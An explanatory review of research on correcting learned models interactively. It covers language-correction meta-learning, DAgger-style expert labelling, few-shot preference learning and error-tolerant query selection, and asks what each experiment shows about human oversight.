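# Correcting learned models interactively: what few-shot learning and related experiments show about human oversight

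## What it means to correct a learned model, and why that might count as oversight

Interactive correction is feedback that a person gives after seeing what a machine did, in order to change what it does next. For example, a robot puts a cup in the wrong place on a table, someone says "more to the left", and the robot tries again. The robot runs on a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. No line of code determines where the cup goes, so the person has to correct the fault by speaking to the robot instead of editing its code.

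Some learned models change their behavior after a few corrective phrases, comparisons, nudges or interruptions. This has made researchers hopeful about oversight, meaning that people can notice what a system does wrong and stop or change it. The hope is reasonable, but it conflates several claims that experiments can test separately, and showing that a robot moves a cup on request settles only one of them.

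### The loop, and what it asks of a person

Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) formalized the loop in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, where they trained a simulated agent to learn from corrections given in words. A person gives an instruction, and the agent attempts the task. The person reviews the trajectory, which is the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took, and replies with a phrase about how to improve it. The agent then tries again with the instruction, the old trajectory and the phrase as input, and the cycle repeats until the result is right or the corrections run out. The agent needs the old trajectory because it can't interpret "more to the left" without a record of where the cup went.

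A correction also has to meet a lower standard than a demonstration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for the best behaviour, independent of any attempt, whereas a correction starts from one imperfect attempt and only has to improve on it.

Other ways of conveying a goal make different demands. An engineer has to write a reward function, the formula that scores what the machine does. To reward "cup in the right place" from camera images, someone may first have to build the perception system that training was meant to produce, as Co-Reyes and colleagues point out. A demonstration requires a person who can do the task, which rules out many of the tasks people want machines to do. A preference, the choice of the better of two attempts, takes almost no skill to give but conveys little. Choosing the second attempt, for example, doesn't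 tell the machine that the cup belongs further left. A worded correction conveys more, but it requires a model that can connect the word "left" to the table in front of it. This ranking rests more on argument than on measurement, since a program produced the corrections in Co-Reyes and colleagues' experiments.

Corrections also vary in what they fix. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry. Supplying 35 fixes this sum, while pointing out the forgotten carry can also fix the next one if the pupil understands it.

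Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, sort such feedback by two distinctions. It can judge what the learner did or direct what it should do, and it can be absolute or relative. With the cup, the four combinations look like this:

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | "Wrong" | "The second try was better" |
| Directing | "Put it on the coaster" | "More to the left" |

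Relative feedback takes less mental effort because it contains less information. For example, "more to the left" gives a direction but not a distance. A teacher may therefore have to give more feedback of this kind.

It is uncertain how much effort people save by answering preference questions instead of showing a robot what to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both concentration and time as effort, and classes demonstrations and descriptions as demanding. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared twelve people who answered preference questions about a robot arm with twelve people from an earlier study who corrected a robot by moving it by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the hand-guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, but with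 groups this small the difference could be due to chance, and without the physical item the averages were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. Answering questions was therefore less physically demanding, but the comparison doesn't show that it took less mental effort.

### Learning from very little

Earlier training lets a model use as little data as one phrase. The usual explanation comes from few-shot learning, which means adapting to a new task from a handful of examples or pieces of feedback. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) gives the example of a model that has seen many kinds of object and must recognise a Segway after seeing one or a few pictures.

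Meta-learning trains for this directly: the model practises on many tasks so that it learns the next one quickly. It has two loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one task. Write θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and L for its error on task i. A few examples from that task show in which direction the error falls, and the weights take a small step that way:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

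Here ∇Lᵢ is the slope of the error and α the size of the step. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights θᵢ′ do on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the results over many tasks, and moves the starting weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The quantity in the second line is the error after adaptation, so the outer loop searches for weights that one small step can improve a great deal, rather than weights that are already good at every task.

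Researchers call the phase with both loops meta-training, and the later trial on new tasks meta-testing. The new tasks normally come from the same distribution as the old ones, with different objects and goals but the same kind of world. Both Finn and colleagues and Co-Reyes and colleagues assume this, so a report that a model learned a task from five corrections leaves out its long training on similar tasks.

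### Where a correction goes

Finn and colleagues' method adapts a model by changing its weights. The change remains after the exchange ends, and it can disturb other behaviour that depends on the same weights.

A correction can also remain in the context, the material the model receives as input. During meta-testing, the weights of Co-Reyes and colleagues' agent stayed fixed while past attempts and corrections accumulated in its input. Adapting to the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning, and it is normally how a chatbot takes a user's correction during a conversation. Such a correction takes effect immediately, but it disappears when the conversation ends unless another part of the system saves it and puts it back into the context.

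The third place is a learned reward, a running estimate of what the person wants, from which the robot works out its movements. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows how widely this idea reaches. It treats a comparison, a demonstration, a push on the arm, a sentence and even a press of the off switch as choices among options, and it assumes that people tend to choose what leads to more reward:

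P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that choice c stands for, and the sum runs over every option available to the person. β measures how reliably people pick the better option. With an off switch, the person can either let the robot carry on or freeze it where it is. Pressing the switch is evidence that carrying on was the worse option, so the estimate of the reward shifts accordingly.

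A learned reward can apply what a person taught to new starting points and new arrangements of the table, but it also reflects what the person neglected to teach. Merker and colleagues describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee, keeping it well clear of the laptop but paying little attention to its distance from people. The robot's estimate of how much that distance matters then reflects accident more than intention. Their method identifies the neglected features, asks preference questions about them and names them in the question. In their twelve-person study, targeting the questions and naming the features both brought the learned reward closer to the true one after ten answers. However, the experimenters supplied the correct list of neglected features, which a robot in a kitchen would have to infer.

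### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Robotics had a reason to collect corrections instead of more demonstrations long before agents took advice in words. A learner that only copies an expert trains on the situations the expert gets into. When it makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error probability of 1% and a run of 100 steps, that allows 100 mistakes, compared with an average of one if errors did not lead to further errors.

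Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts from a learner that has copied some demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts, and the system records the states it reaches.
2. An expert labels those states with the action that would have been right in each.
3. The learner retrains on all the labels collected so far.

The training data now include situations caused by the learner's own mistakes and show how to recover from them. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, if an expert who took over after any single wrong action could recover quickly. If one wrong action does lasting damage, the guarantee weakens, in the worst case to the earlier T² bound.

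Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game, with a human expert who supplied the right steering for each image. Extra laps by the expert did not help a learner that only copied the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. Each round used about 1,000 images, for a total of about 15,000 labels, far more than a handful.

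People find this kind of labelling awkward. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers give worse labels when the wheel has no effect on the car, or affects it only at random moments, because they can't properly sense how the car responds. In their human-gated variant, the person decides when to step in. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner, and only these recoveries enter the training data. On a real car among simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. Plain DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while pure copying had one collision and left the road six times. Because there were so few runs, Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests.

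The driver's takeovers also helped identify where the policy was unsafe. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the system logged how much they disagreed each time the driver intervened. The average disagreement over the last quarter of the interventions served as a threshold for risk. In simulation, runs that began in states above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of runs that began below it. A person's interventions can thus help show where a policy shouldn't be trusted, including in states the person never visited. But the method relies on the driver's judgment of what is unsafe, and Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that it does not suit domains where a person cannot quickly spot danger and react.

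### Why researchers hoped this would serve oversight

Correction is attractive because nobody has to specify the goal completely in advance. Celemin and colleagues observe that in interactive imitation learning, the true objective often exists only in the teacher's mind. The algorithm works with a substitute objective that it computes from the teacher's feedback, and the teacher only has to recognise a bad result. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes physical correction as one of the forms of teaching that put people in a more supervisory role, where the robot attempts the task while a person watches and can intervene.

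Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay from an explanatory website, makes the argument for AI systems in general, using a question-answering system as its example. Training on a database of human answers teaches the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or should admit ignorance. The database also lacks the questions that users ask in response to the system's own errors. Having people score the system's actual answers avoids both problems, and the essay argues that more human interaction tends to be preferable for control. The drawback it identifies is the human labour required, because feedback on one system's answers is of limited use for training another and becomes outdated as the system changes. One proposal is to train a second model to predict people's ratings, which saves labour but puts a learned model in the person's place.

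All of this assumes, as Celemin and colleagues state openly, that satisfying the feedback also satisfies the real objective. That assumption fails if the teacher misses something. Theories of corrigibility, the property of a system that does not resist correction or shutdown, include further requirements.

### What to ask of each case

Whether an experiment bears on oversight depends first on who made the corrections. Many studies use a simulated corrector, a program or model that stands in for a person and often has access to the right answer. In Ross and colleagues' *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. Success with such a teacher shows that a model can use good corrections, but not whether people would supply them. Celemin and colleagues note that human teachers are inconsistent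 and make mistakes.

The corrector must also be able to see the error. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Chelsea Finn, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the meta-learning method above, describes a bird classifier that relies on the trees in the background. A person could tell it to ignore the trees, but only after noticing that it relied on them. Her group therefore built an interface that shows people the model's right and wrong answers side by side, and non-specialists found it fairly easy to identify the difference. People can spot a wrongly placed cup without such an interface, but every reader of a long piece of software may miss a subtle flaw in it.

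Uptake is the share of corrections after which the model does what the correction asked. It differs from success, because a robot that moves the cup left every time it is told to has perfect uptake, even if the cup belonged on the right. Teachability is the number of corrections a model needs before it succeeds. Most demonstrations of the technique highlight a low number.

Retention is whether a correction still holds in later turns, later sessions or other tasks. An overseer who has to keep repeating the same correction has influence over the system but not much control.

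Selectivity is the rate at which a model follows right corrections minus the rate at which it follows wrong ones. If it follows 90 per cent of both, its selectivity is zero, and the quality of the outcome depends entirely on the person correcting it. An experiment in which every correction is right cannot measure selectivity, no matter how many the model follows.

The last issue is transfer, which is whether the ability to take corrections extends to tasks unlike those in training. Finn wants one remark about trees to change every prediction it applies to, as a good student would revise a whole misunderstanding. She also warns that the model may form a new misconception in the process, so someone has to check again.

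## A simulated agent trained to learn from worded corrections

Co-Reyes and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simulated building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different colour. The agent has to fetch an object from one room and carry it to a coloured square in another. It sees only the seven-by-seven patch of grid around it, and closed doors block its view. The instruction specifies the object and the square but not which rooms they are in. Corrections can supply that information, so the task is a good way to measure how much a few phrases change a learned model's behaviour.

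### One task, five subgoals

In a talk about the work, Co-Reyes and colleagues showed a run with the instruction "Move blue triangle to green goal". The triangle was in the blue room and the green square in the red room. A program breaks such a task into five subgoals:

1. Enter the blue room.
2. Pick up the blue triangle.
3. Exit the blue room.
4. Enter the red room.
5. Go to the green goal.

After each attempt, the program finds the first subgoal that the agent failed to complete and sends it as the correction. The corrections therefore also reveal how far each attempt got:

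| Attempt | Subgoals completed before the first failure | Correction that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Enter the blue room" |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | "Enter the red room" |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | "Exit the blue room" |
| 4 | 1 | "Pick up the blue triangle" |
| 5 | All five | None |

The first correction mentioned only the blue room, but on the next attempt the agent also picked up the triangle and left the room, presumably because the instruction had already named the triangle. The next correction, "enter the red room", backfired, and the agent did not even leave the blue room. On the attempt after that, it did not pick up the triangle. One more phrase then led to complete success. The researchers chose to show this run, and even here the agent responded unevenly to corrections.

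The paper also describes a failed run in which the agent fetched a green ball from the purple room, received the correction "go to the green goal", and on the next attempt went there without the ball. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest varying the corrections more in training and trying a different one when the agent can't interpret the first. A person might add "and bring the ball" without thinking, but their program could only choose corrections from the fixed list.

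### How the model takes in a correction

The model has three parts, all of them small neural networks. The instruction module turns the instruction into a list of numbers. The correction module does the same for everything that has happened since. It pairs each past attempt with the phrase that followed it, converts each pair into 32 numbers, and averages the results:

z = (1/n) Σⱼ f(τⱼ, cⱼ)

Here τⱼ is attempt j, cⱼ is the correction to it, f is the network that converts the pair, and n is the number of corrections so far. In the six-room task, the module compresses its input severely, reading only every 25th state of a 100-step attempt and reducing the attempt and the phrase to four numbers each before combining them. The policy module takes z, the encoded instruction and the agent's current view, and outputs a probability for each of six actions: four moves, picking up and dropping.

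Because z stays the same size however many corrections go into it, the model can accept ten corrections after training with at most five. But z is an average, so it doesn't depend on the order of the attempts and phrases. A person who said "enter the blue room" and then realised it should have been the red one could not cancel the first phrase, since both would stay in the average with equal weight. The experiments did not include this case, because all the corrections for a task came from one consistent list.

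### Training with an expert for every task

The word "blue" means nothing to the model at first, and nobody labels the blue door for it. It learns to connect the word with the door from an expert, which is a near-optimal policy for one task. Co-Reyes and colleagues produced the experts by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. In the six-room task, the reward was a bonus of 100 for each newly completed subgoal, minus a small penalty that grew with the distance to the next subgoal. According to the notes to the published program, *Code for running "Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning"*, the training script first checks that every saved expert succeeds at its task.

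Meta-training then follows a variant of DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches. For each training task:

1. The agent attempts the task with the instruction alone.
2. The expert labels every state of that attempt with the action it would have taken there.
3. The program issues a correction.
4. The agent tries again with the attempt and the correction as extra input, the expert labels the new states, and the cycle continues for up to five corrections.

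The model then trains on all the labelled states to predict the expert's action from the instruction, the history of corrections and the current view. It has to use the phrases to predict well, because two tasks with the same instruction can have their objects in different rooms and so require different actions. The improved model then goes through all the tasks again. In the six-room building, training took six such rounds in 1,700 environments, with five corrections per environment in each round, or 51,000 corrections in total.

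### What the corrections changed

There are 3,240 possible lists of five subgoals, and Co-Reyes and colleagues kept the lists for the test tasks out of the training set. They measured the completion rate, the share of the five subgoals that the agent achieved, and averaged it over five runs of the experiment with different random seeds. A rate of 0.82 means that the agent achieved about four of the five subgoals on average. The rate doesn't measure how often the agent delivered the object, because an agent that always stopped one step short would score 0.80 without delivering anything.

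The second test domain was a simulated gripper that pushes one of three movable blocks to a target among five fixed blocks. An instruction such as "Move red block close to magenta block" doesn't specify the exact position. The corrections name the correct block, a direction ("Move a little left") or a relation to another block ("Move left of the white block"), and the program picks among these types at random. The completion rate here is the share of the block's initial distance to the target that the agent has closed.

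| Input to the agent | Six rooms | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| No correction yet | 0.066 | 0.65 |
| 1 correction | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 2 corrections | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 corrections | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 corrections | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 corrections | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10 corrections | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| All the information at once, no corrections | 0.73 | 0.96 |

In the building, the agent almost always failed without corrections and often succeeded with them. In the pushing task, the instruction alone got the agent most of the way, and five corrections closed about 70% of the remaining gap.

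The bottom row shows the results for a comparison agent that received all its information at the start, either the full list of subgoals in the building or the target's coordinates in the pushing task. In the building, the corrected agent matched it after three corrections and did better after four. Co-Reyes and colleagues conclude that the corrected agent did better despite receiving less information, and suggest that it may be easier for a model to connect one phrase with one change in behaviour than to turn a long list into a whole plan. But the corrected agent also had its earlier attempts and feedback on them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of shorter messages from that of repeated tries. In the pushing task, the agent given exact coordinates still did better than the one given five corrections.

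In the six-room task, the agent still had a completion rate of 0.79 after five corrections when the instruction was removed, because the corrections themselves name the object and the goal. When its past attempts were removed instead, the rate was 0.77. Showing the agent only the latest correction lowered the rate most, to 0.63. In that version, the rate fell from 0.49 to 0.44 between the first and second corrections, as the agent undid its earlier progress. A correction therefore kept affecting later attempts largely because the system fed it back in each time.

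Co-Reyes and colleagues tested the removal of past attempts only in the building, where the corrections are absolute, so the small loss they found is only weak evidence about relative corrections such as "move a little left".

They also tested the agent on objects it had not seen in training. For example, it might never have seen a green triangle, but would have seen other green objects and other triangles. Its completion rate was 0.75 after five corrections, compared with 0.57 for the agent that received all the subgoals at once. This shows that the model could recombine familiar words, but it did not have to learn a new colour or kind of object.

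A correct phrase could also make the agent do worse. In one pushing run, the agent had nearly reached the target after two corrections. After two more corrections to go near the green block, it took a new path that put that block between it and the target. The phrases correctly described the destination but did not specify a route.

### The price of learning from five attempts

Reinforcement learning on a new test task needed more than 1,000 attempts to match what the corrected agent achieved with five. It eventually did better, but it had access to the reward for the test task. A policy trained on the other tasks and then fine-tuned with the reward still needed over 1,000 attempts.

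These figures don't include the practice needed to train the experts. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained them with the same algorithm and reward as the comparison policies, so each expert presumably also needed at least 1,000 attempts. For 1,700 experts, that would be at least 1.7 million attempts before the agent received its first correction on a test task. Since the method saves about 1,000 attempts per new task, it would reduce total practice only after roughly 1,700 new tasks. The preparation could still be worthwhile if the corrections came from people, because simulated attempts are easier to supply than a person's time.

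Co-Reyes and colleagues tested whether the words mattered, or whether any feedback would do, by training a version that received the total reward of each attempt instead of a phrase. It did poorly in the building but reasonably well at pushing blocks. An agent can learn from a single score that the block came closer, and adjust from there, but it can't learn which of six doors to open.

### Why "yes" and "no" helped so little

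Two further kinds of correction in the building convey less than a subgoal does. Directional corrections point to one of eight compass directions, as in "goal room is southwest", and yes/no corrections say things like "you are in the wrong room". After five rounds the completion rates were:

| Type of correction | After 1 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Directional | 0.24 | 0.56 |
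| Yes/no | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Mixture of types | 0.24 | 0.61 |

Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the ranking to the amount of information in each correction. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes. Picking out one list among 3,240 takes log₂ 3,240, or about 11.7 bits. Five yes/no answers supply at most five bits, enough to tell 32 lists apart, so by this measure no agent could identify the full list from those answers.

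However, the calculation leaves out the information in the instruction. The number 3,240 is the product of six object colours, three shapes, six goal colours and 30 ordered pairs of different rooms. The instruction gives the colours and the shape, so only the room pair is unknown. Identifying it among 30 takes 4.9 bits, so five well-chosen yes/no answers would be just enough.

The answers the agent received were not well chosen, since they concerned whatever it had happened to do. "Wrong room" rules out one room in six, which gives only about a quarter of a bit of information. In *Ask Before You Act* (2022), the agent instead composes its own question after each action, and an oracle answers only "true" or "false". An agent that can ask whether the object is in one of the three rooms on the left gets a full bit from the answer.

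Even the poor answers should have helped more than they did. An agent that tried one new door per attempt and ruled out each wrong room would know where the object was after five corrections. Just fetching the object and leaving the room would then complete three of the five subgoals, a rate of 0.6. Co-Reyes and colleagues' agent reached 0.09. Before any correction, its rate was 0.066, below the rate of about 0.1 it would have achieved by opening a random door and doing everything else right.

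A likely reason is that the training never showed the agent how to search. Each expert had practised on its own task and went straight to the right room, so its labels contained no examples of trying a door, finding nothing and moving on. Co-Reyes and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the results better than the bit count alone. The bit count alone also doesn't explain the gap between directional and subgoal corrections. Five compass directions can carry up to 15 bits, more than the whole list requires, but the agent's completion score with them was only 0.56.

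The subgoal corrections show a similar pattern. Only the two that say which room to enter add information that the instruction lacks, so an ideal agent would finish the task after two corrections. The trained agent's task completion was only 0.65 after two corrections and kept improving up to ten. The later corrections must have helped it carry out a task it already had enough information to complete. Similarly, the agent that received all five subgoals at once had all the information it needed, but its task completion was only 0.73.

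Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, put the information argument on a firmer footing. Their example is a hidden solution of L steps, with |S| options for each step. They measure difficulty by, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which the feedback so far still leaves the value of the next attempt open. It grows as follows:

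| Feedback | Growth of difficulty | With L = 5 and \|S\| = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | \|S\|ᴸ | About 60 million |
| Where the first mistake is | \|S\| × L | 180 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses the building's five subgoals and the 36 phrases that its corrections can contain. Its values are orders of magnitude, not predicted numbers of attempts. Co-Reyes and colleagues' subgoal corrections match the third row, and the table shows why correcting the first mistake is so much more useful than a verdict on the whole attempt. But Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can check any candidate solution against the feedback and that the feedback is not systematically misleading. The theory explains how much a correction can help, but the agent's ability to use it depends on training.

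### What stood in for the person

No person took part in the experiment, which is its biggest limit as evidence for oversight. A program that always had the right list of subgoals wrote every correction from a fixed grammar. Co-Reyes and colleagues call this "fake language" and leave real language to future work. Their poster invited readers to try a public demo, but the results in both the poster and the paper came from the program's corrections.

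Every correction was also right, so the agent could learn to follow whatever it received. It seems to have done so, since it hardly needed the instruction. The experiment didn't test corrections that contradicted the instruction, so it doesn't measure selectivity.

The test tasks were new only in a narrow sense. More than half of the 3,240 lists were in the training set, and if the split was random, about 98 per cent of the test lists had a counterpart in training that differed only in the colour of the goal square. The experiment shows transfer to new combinations within one building, but it did not test transfer to buildings with new features, such as stairs. The appeal of corrections was that nobody would have to write a reward, but meta-training required a reward and an expert for each task, so the method removes the need for a reward only in later tasks.

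Later work has loosened several of these restrictions, usually one at a time. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) varied the fixed wording by using the language model GPT-4 to rephrase template sentences about what an agent had just done wrong and what it should do next. Across four simulated environments, the average score was 38 per cent for agents trained without language, 48 per cent for those trained with the templates and 58 per cent for those trained with the varied wording. The agents also adapted to a task outside their training after 5 to 20 example runs, but this involved changing their weights, so they were not adapting from a few remarks alone.

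Xi and colleagues also tried feedback that was irrelevant, redundant or misleading, for instance by naming the wrong action. Agents given this feedback did about as well as agents trained without language. This is more reassuring than a test with only correct feedback, but because the feedback was mixed, we can't tell how often an agent followed a plainly wrong instruction. GPT-4 took the place of a human teacher in these tests because recruiting people was expensive. It based its feedback on the true state of the environment and a comparison with an expert's actions.

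In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) tested an assistant with people. They trained it together with a simulated partner that knew which of two kinds of object to collect, then replaced the partner with a human user. The assistant learned the target by watching its partner, without any words. In one simulated version, where the partner lost points for every move, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the partner alone. Human users also scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it. The study showed that an ability learned with a simulated partner can carry over to people, although the user had only one bit to convey and training still depended on a shared reward.

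The need for a teacher who knows the answer has been harder to remove. Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), the teacher is still a model with private knowledge that the student can't see. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also trains on tasks where a program can verify success. Both methods avoid a separate expert for each task, but they still depend on problems whose answers someone already has a way to check.

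## Learning what people want from a few of their judgements

Choosing the better of two attempts conveys at most one bit of information. The experiments in Co-Reyes and colleagues' building showed that an agent may learn little from five yes/no corrections, which also carry at most one bit each. Researchers have nevertheless adapted robots and language models with fairly few judgements. They usually start from a system that has already learned a lot about what people might want, so the new judgements only have to adjust it.

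### How choices become a reward

To fit a learned reward, or reward model, to people's choices, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, apply it to short clips of a robot's behaviour:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the steps in each clip. The formula is the rule for human choices from the first section, with two options and β set to 1.

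Suppose the model gives a total reward of 2 to a clip in which a cup lands near its coaster, and 1 to a clip in which it lands far away. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The slope of the error determines how strongly training pushes the two totals apart or together. Its size is 0.27 if the person picks the first clip and 0.73 if they pick the second, so the answer the model rated less likely changes the reward almost three times as much. This is useful when the model is wrong, but a careless click on the wrong clip has the same effect.

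The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the answer equally well. A choice also doesn't show why the person made it. The person may have liked where the cup landed, or how slowly the arm moved. A neural network trained from scratch needs many comparisons to distinguish between such reasons, and Hejna and Sadigh put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands.

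### Starting from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh meta-train the reward model on other tasks. A robot that has learned what counts as opening a window or a drawer needs less information to learn what counts as opening a door. The training uses Finn and colleagues' two loops, with the Bradley-Terry error in place of the task error L.

When a new task arrives, the system repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the system selects pairs of clips from its behaviour. It favours pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree about what the user will prefer.
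2. The user picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model goes back to its pretrained weights and adapts to all the answers so far.
4. The robot practises by reinforcement learning, using the adapted reward.

A version that kept training from its latest weights did worse than one that returned to the pretrained weights, though it still generally did better than a method without pretraining.

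The main tests used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten tasks and tested on six others. They allowed 200 comparisons for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for a sweeping task. These budgets were a twentieth of the largest budgets used with an earlier method, PEBBLE. The pretrained system reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons.

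The twentyfold saving doesn't count the 1.5 million comparisons used in pretraining (6,000 for each of 25 variations on ten tasks). A program labelled these from the known rewards, so they took no human time. If people had to label them, the saving would offset that work after about 32 tasks as demanding as sweeping, or about 400 as easy as closing a window.

Researchers have applied the idea to language models by treating each user as a task. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that a separate reward model for each user would overfit to that user's few comparisons, while a single model for everyone would miss the differences between users.

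### Which answers came from people

A program answered all the questions in the six-task test too, by looking up the true reward. Real people took part only in four smaller simulated experiments:

| Task | Comparisons per policy | People |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a hidden goal | 36 | 1 |
| Reaching a hidden goal with a two-part arm | 48 | 4 |
| Closing a window | 64 | 1 |
| Closing a door | 100 | 1 |

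One expert who knew both the method and the test tasks did all four experiments. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, did only the reaching task. Answering took between 22 minutes and an hour per task, including time spent waiting while four policies trained in parallel. The pretrained system did better than PEBBLE with all four people on the reaching task. It also learned to close the window, which PEBBLE could not do at all.

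The pairs on which the reward models disagreed most strongly often looked identical to a person, a problem that had not shown up when the program gave the answers. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random. With the pretrained system, the expert skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately in the window and door tasks, probably because the robot soon began to handle objects, and a closed window is easy to tell from an open one.

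Wrong answers did little harm when at least 75% of a user's choices agreed with the true reward, but performance declined when fewer did. This result comes from only four users on one task, so 75% is only a rough threshold.

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method on a real robot arm, but their list of feedback budgets does not mark the feedback for those runs as human. They trained the arm's policies in simulation, using 200 comparisons for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then moved them to the real arm. On average, the arm ended 5.6 and 6.1 cm from the two reaching goals, and the block ended 5.6 and 18.8 cm from its two goals. These distances were all shorter than PEBBLE's, but they all exceeded Hejna and Sadigh's limits for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

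### Asking questions that allow for wrong answers

A wrong answer can do more damage when a system asks fewer questions. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) compare the problem to a guessing game in which one player asks yes/no questions to find out what the other is thinking of, and some of the answers may be false. Their method, ANOLE, looks for the user's goal among candidate tasks that resemble those in its training. For each candidate, a learned predictor estimates which of two attempts a person with that goal would prefer. The user's answer supports the candidates whose predictions match it and counts against the others.

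A simple binary search would discard every contradicted candidate, so one slip could eliminate the right one. ANOLE gives each candidate a weight instead:

w = Σ C(n, ℓ), with ℓ running from 0 to E − m

Here n is the number of questions left, m the number of answers that have contradicted the candidate, and E the number of wrong answers to allow for. C(n, ℓ) counts the ways to choose which ℓ of the remaining answers will be wrong. The sum counts the ways the remaining answers could turn out if this candidate were the right one. The total over all candidates is called Berlekamp's volume.

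Ren and colleagues used ten questions and allowed for two wrong answers. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. The weight falls to 46 if the first answer supports the candidate and to 10 if the answer contradicts it. A second contradiction on the next question would reduce the weight to 1, and a third would eliminate the candidate.

To choose a question, ANOLE samples 100 pairs of attempts. For each pair, it calculates what the candidates' total weight would be after each of the two possible answers, then picks the pair whose larger total is smallest. An ideal question halves the total weight whichever answer the person gives. After ten questions, ANOLE selects the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

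Allowing for errors uses up most of the information in the answers. Ten reliable answers could single out one candidate among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Allowing for up to two errors reduces this to 1,024/56, or about 18, so ANOLE starts with only 18 candidates.

In the tests, simulated walking robots had to find out which direction, speed or location a user had in mind. A program compared the attempts by their true reward and then reversed each answer with a fixed probability. The middle column below gives the chance that more than two of ten answers are wrong, which is more than the method allows for:

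| Error rate | More than two wrong | ANOLE compared with simple binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About equal |
| 0.1 | 7% | ANOLE ahead |
| 0.2 | 32% | Both decline, binary search much more |
| 0.3 | 62% | ANOLE's lead is larger still |

Ren and colleagues also tried a more common model of human error, in which people err mostly when two attempts are nearly equal. The questions were usually clear enough that there were hardly any errors, and ANOLE had no advantage. Its benefit is therefore limited to errors unrelated to how hard the question is.

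In a small test, human answers were wrong 6.2% of the time, compared with 20% for the program's answers, and the robots did better with the human answers. However, the experimenters had assigned the goal and displayed it as an arrow next to the robots' paths, so the participant only had to judge which path followed the arrow better.

ANOLE is selective in a limited way, because it can override an answer that conflicts with most of the others. This doesn't protect it against a person who consistently misunderstands the task, because that person's answers all support the same wrong candidate.

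### Expert feedback for language models

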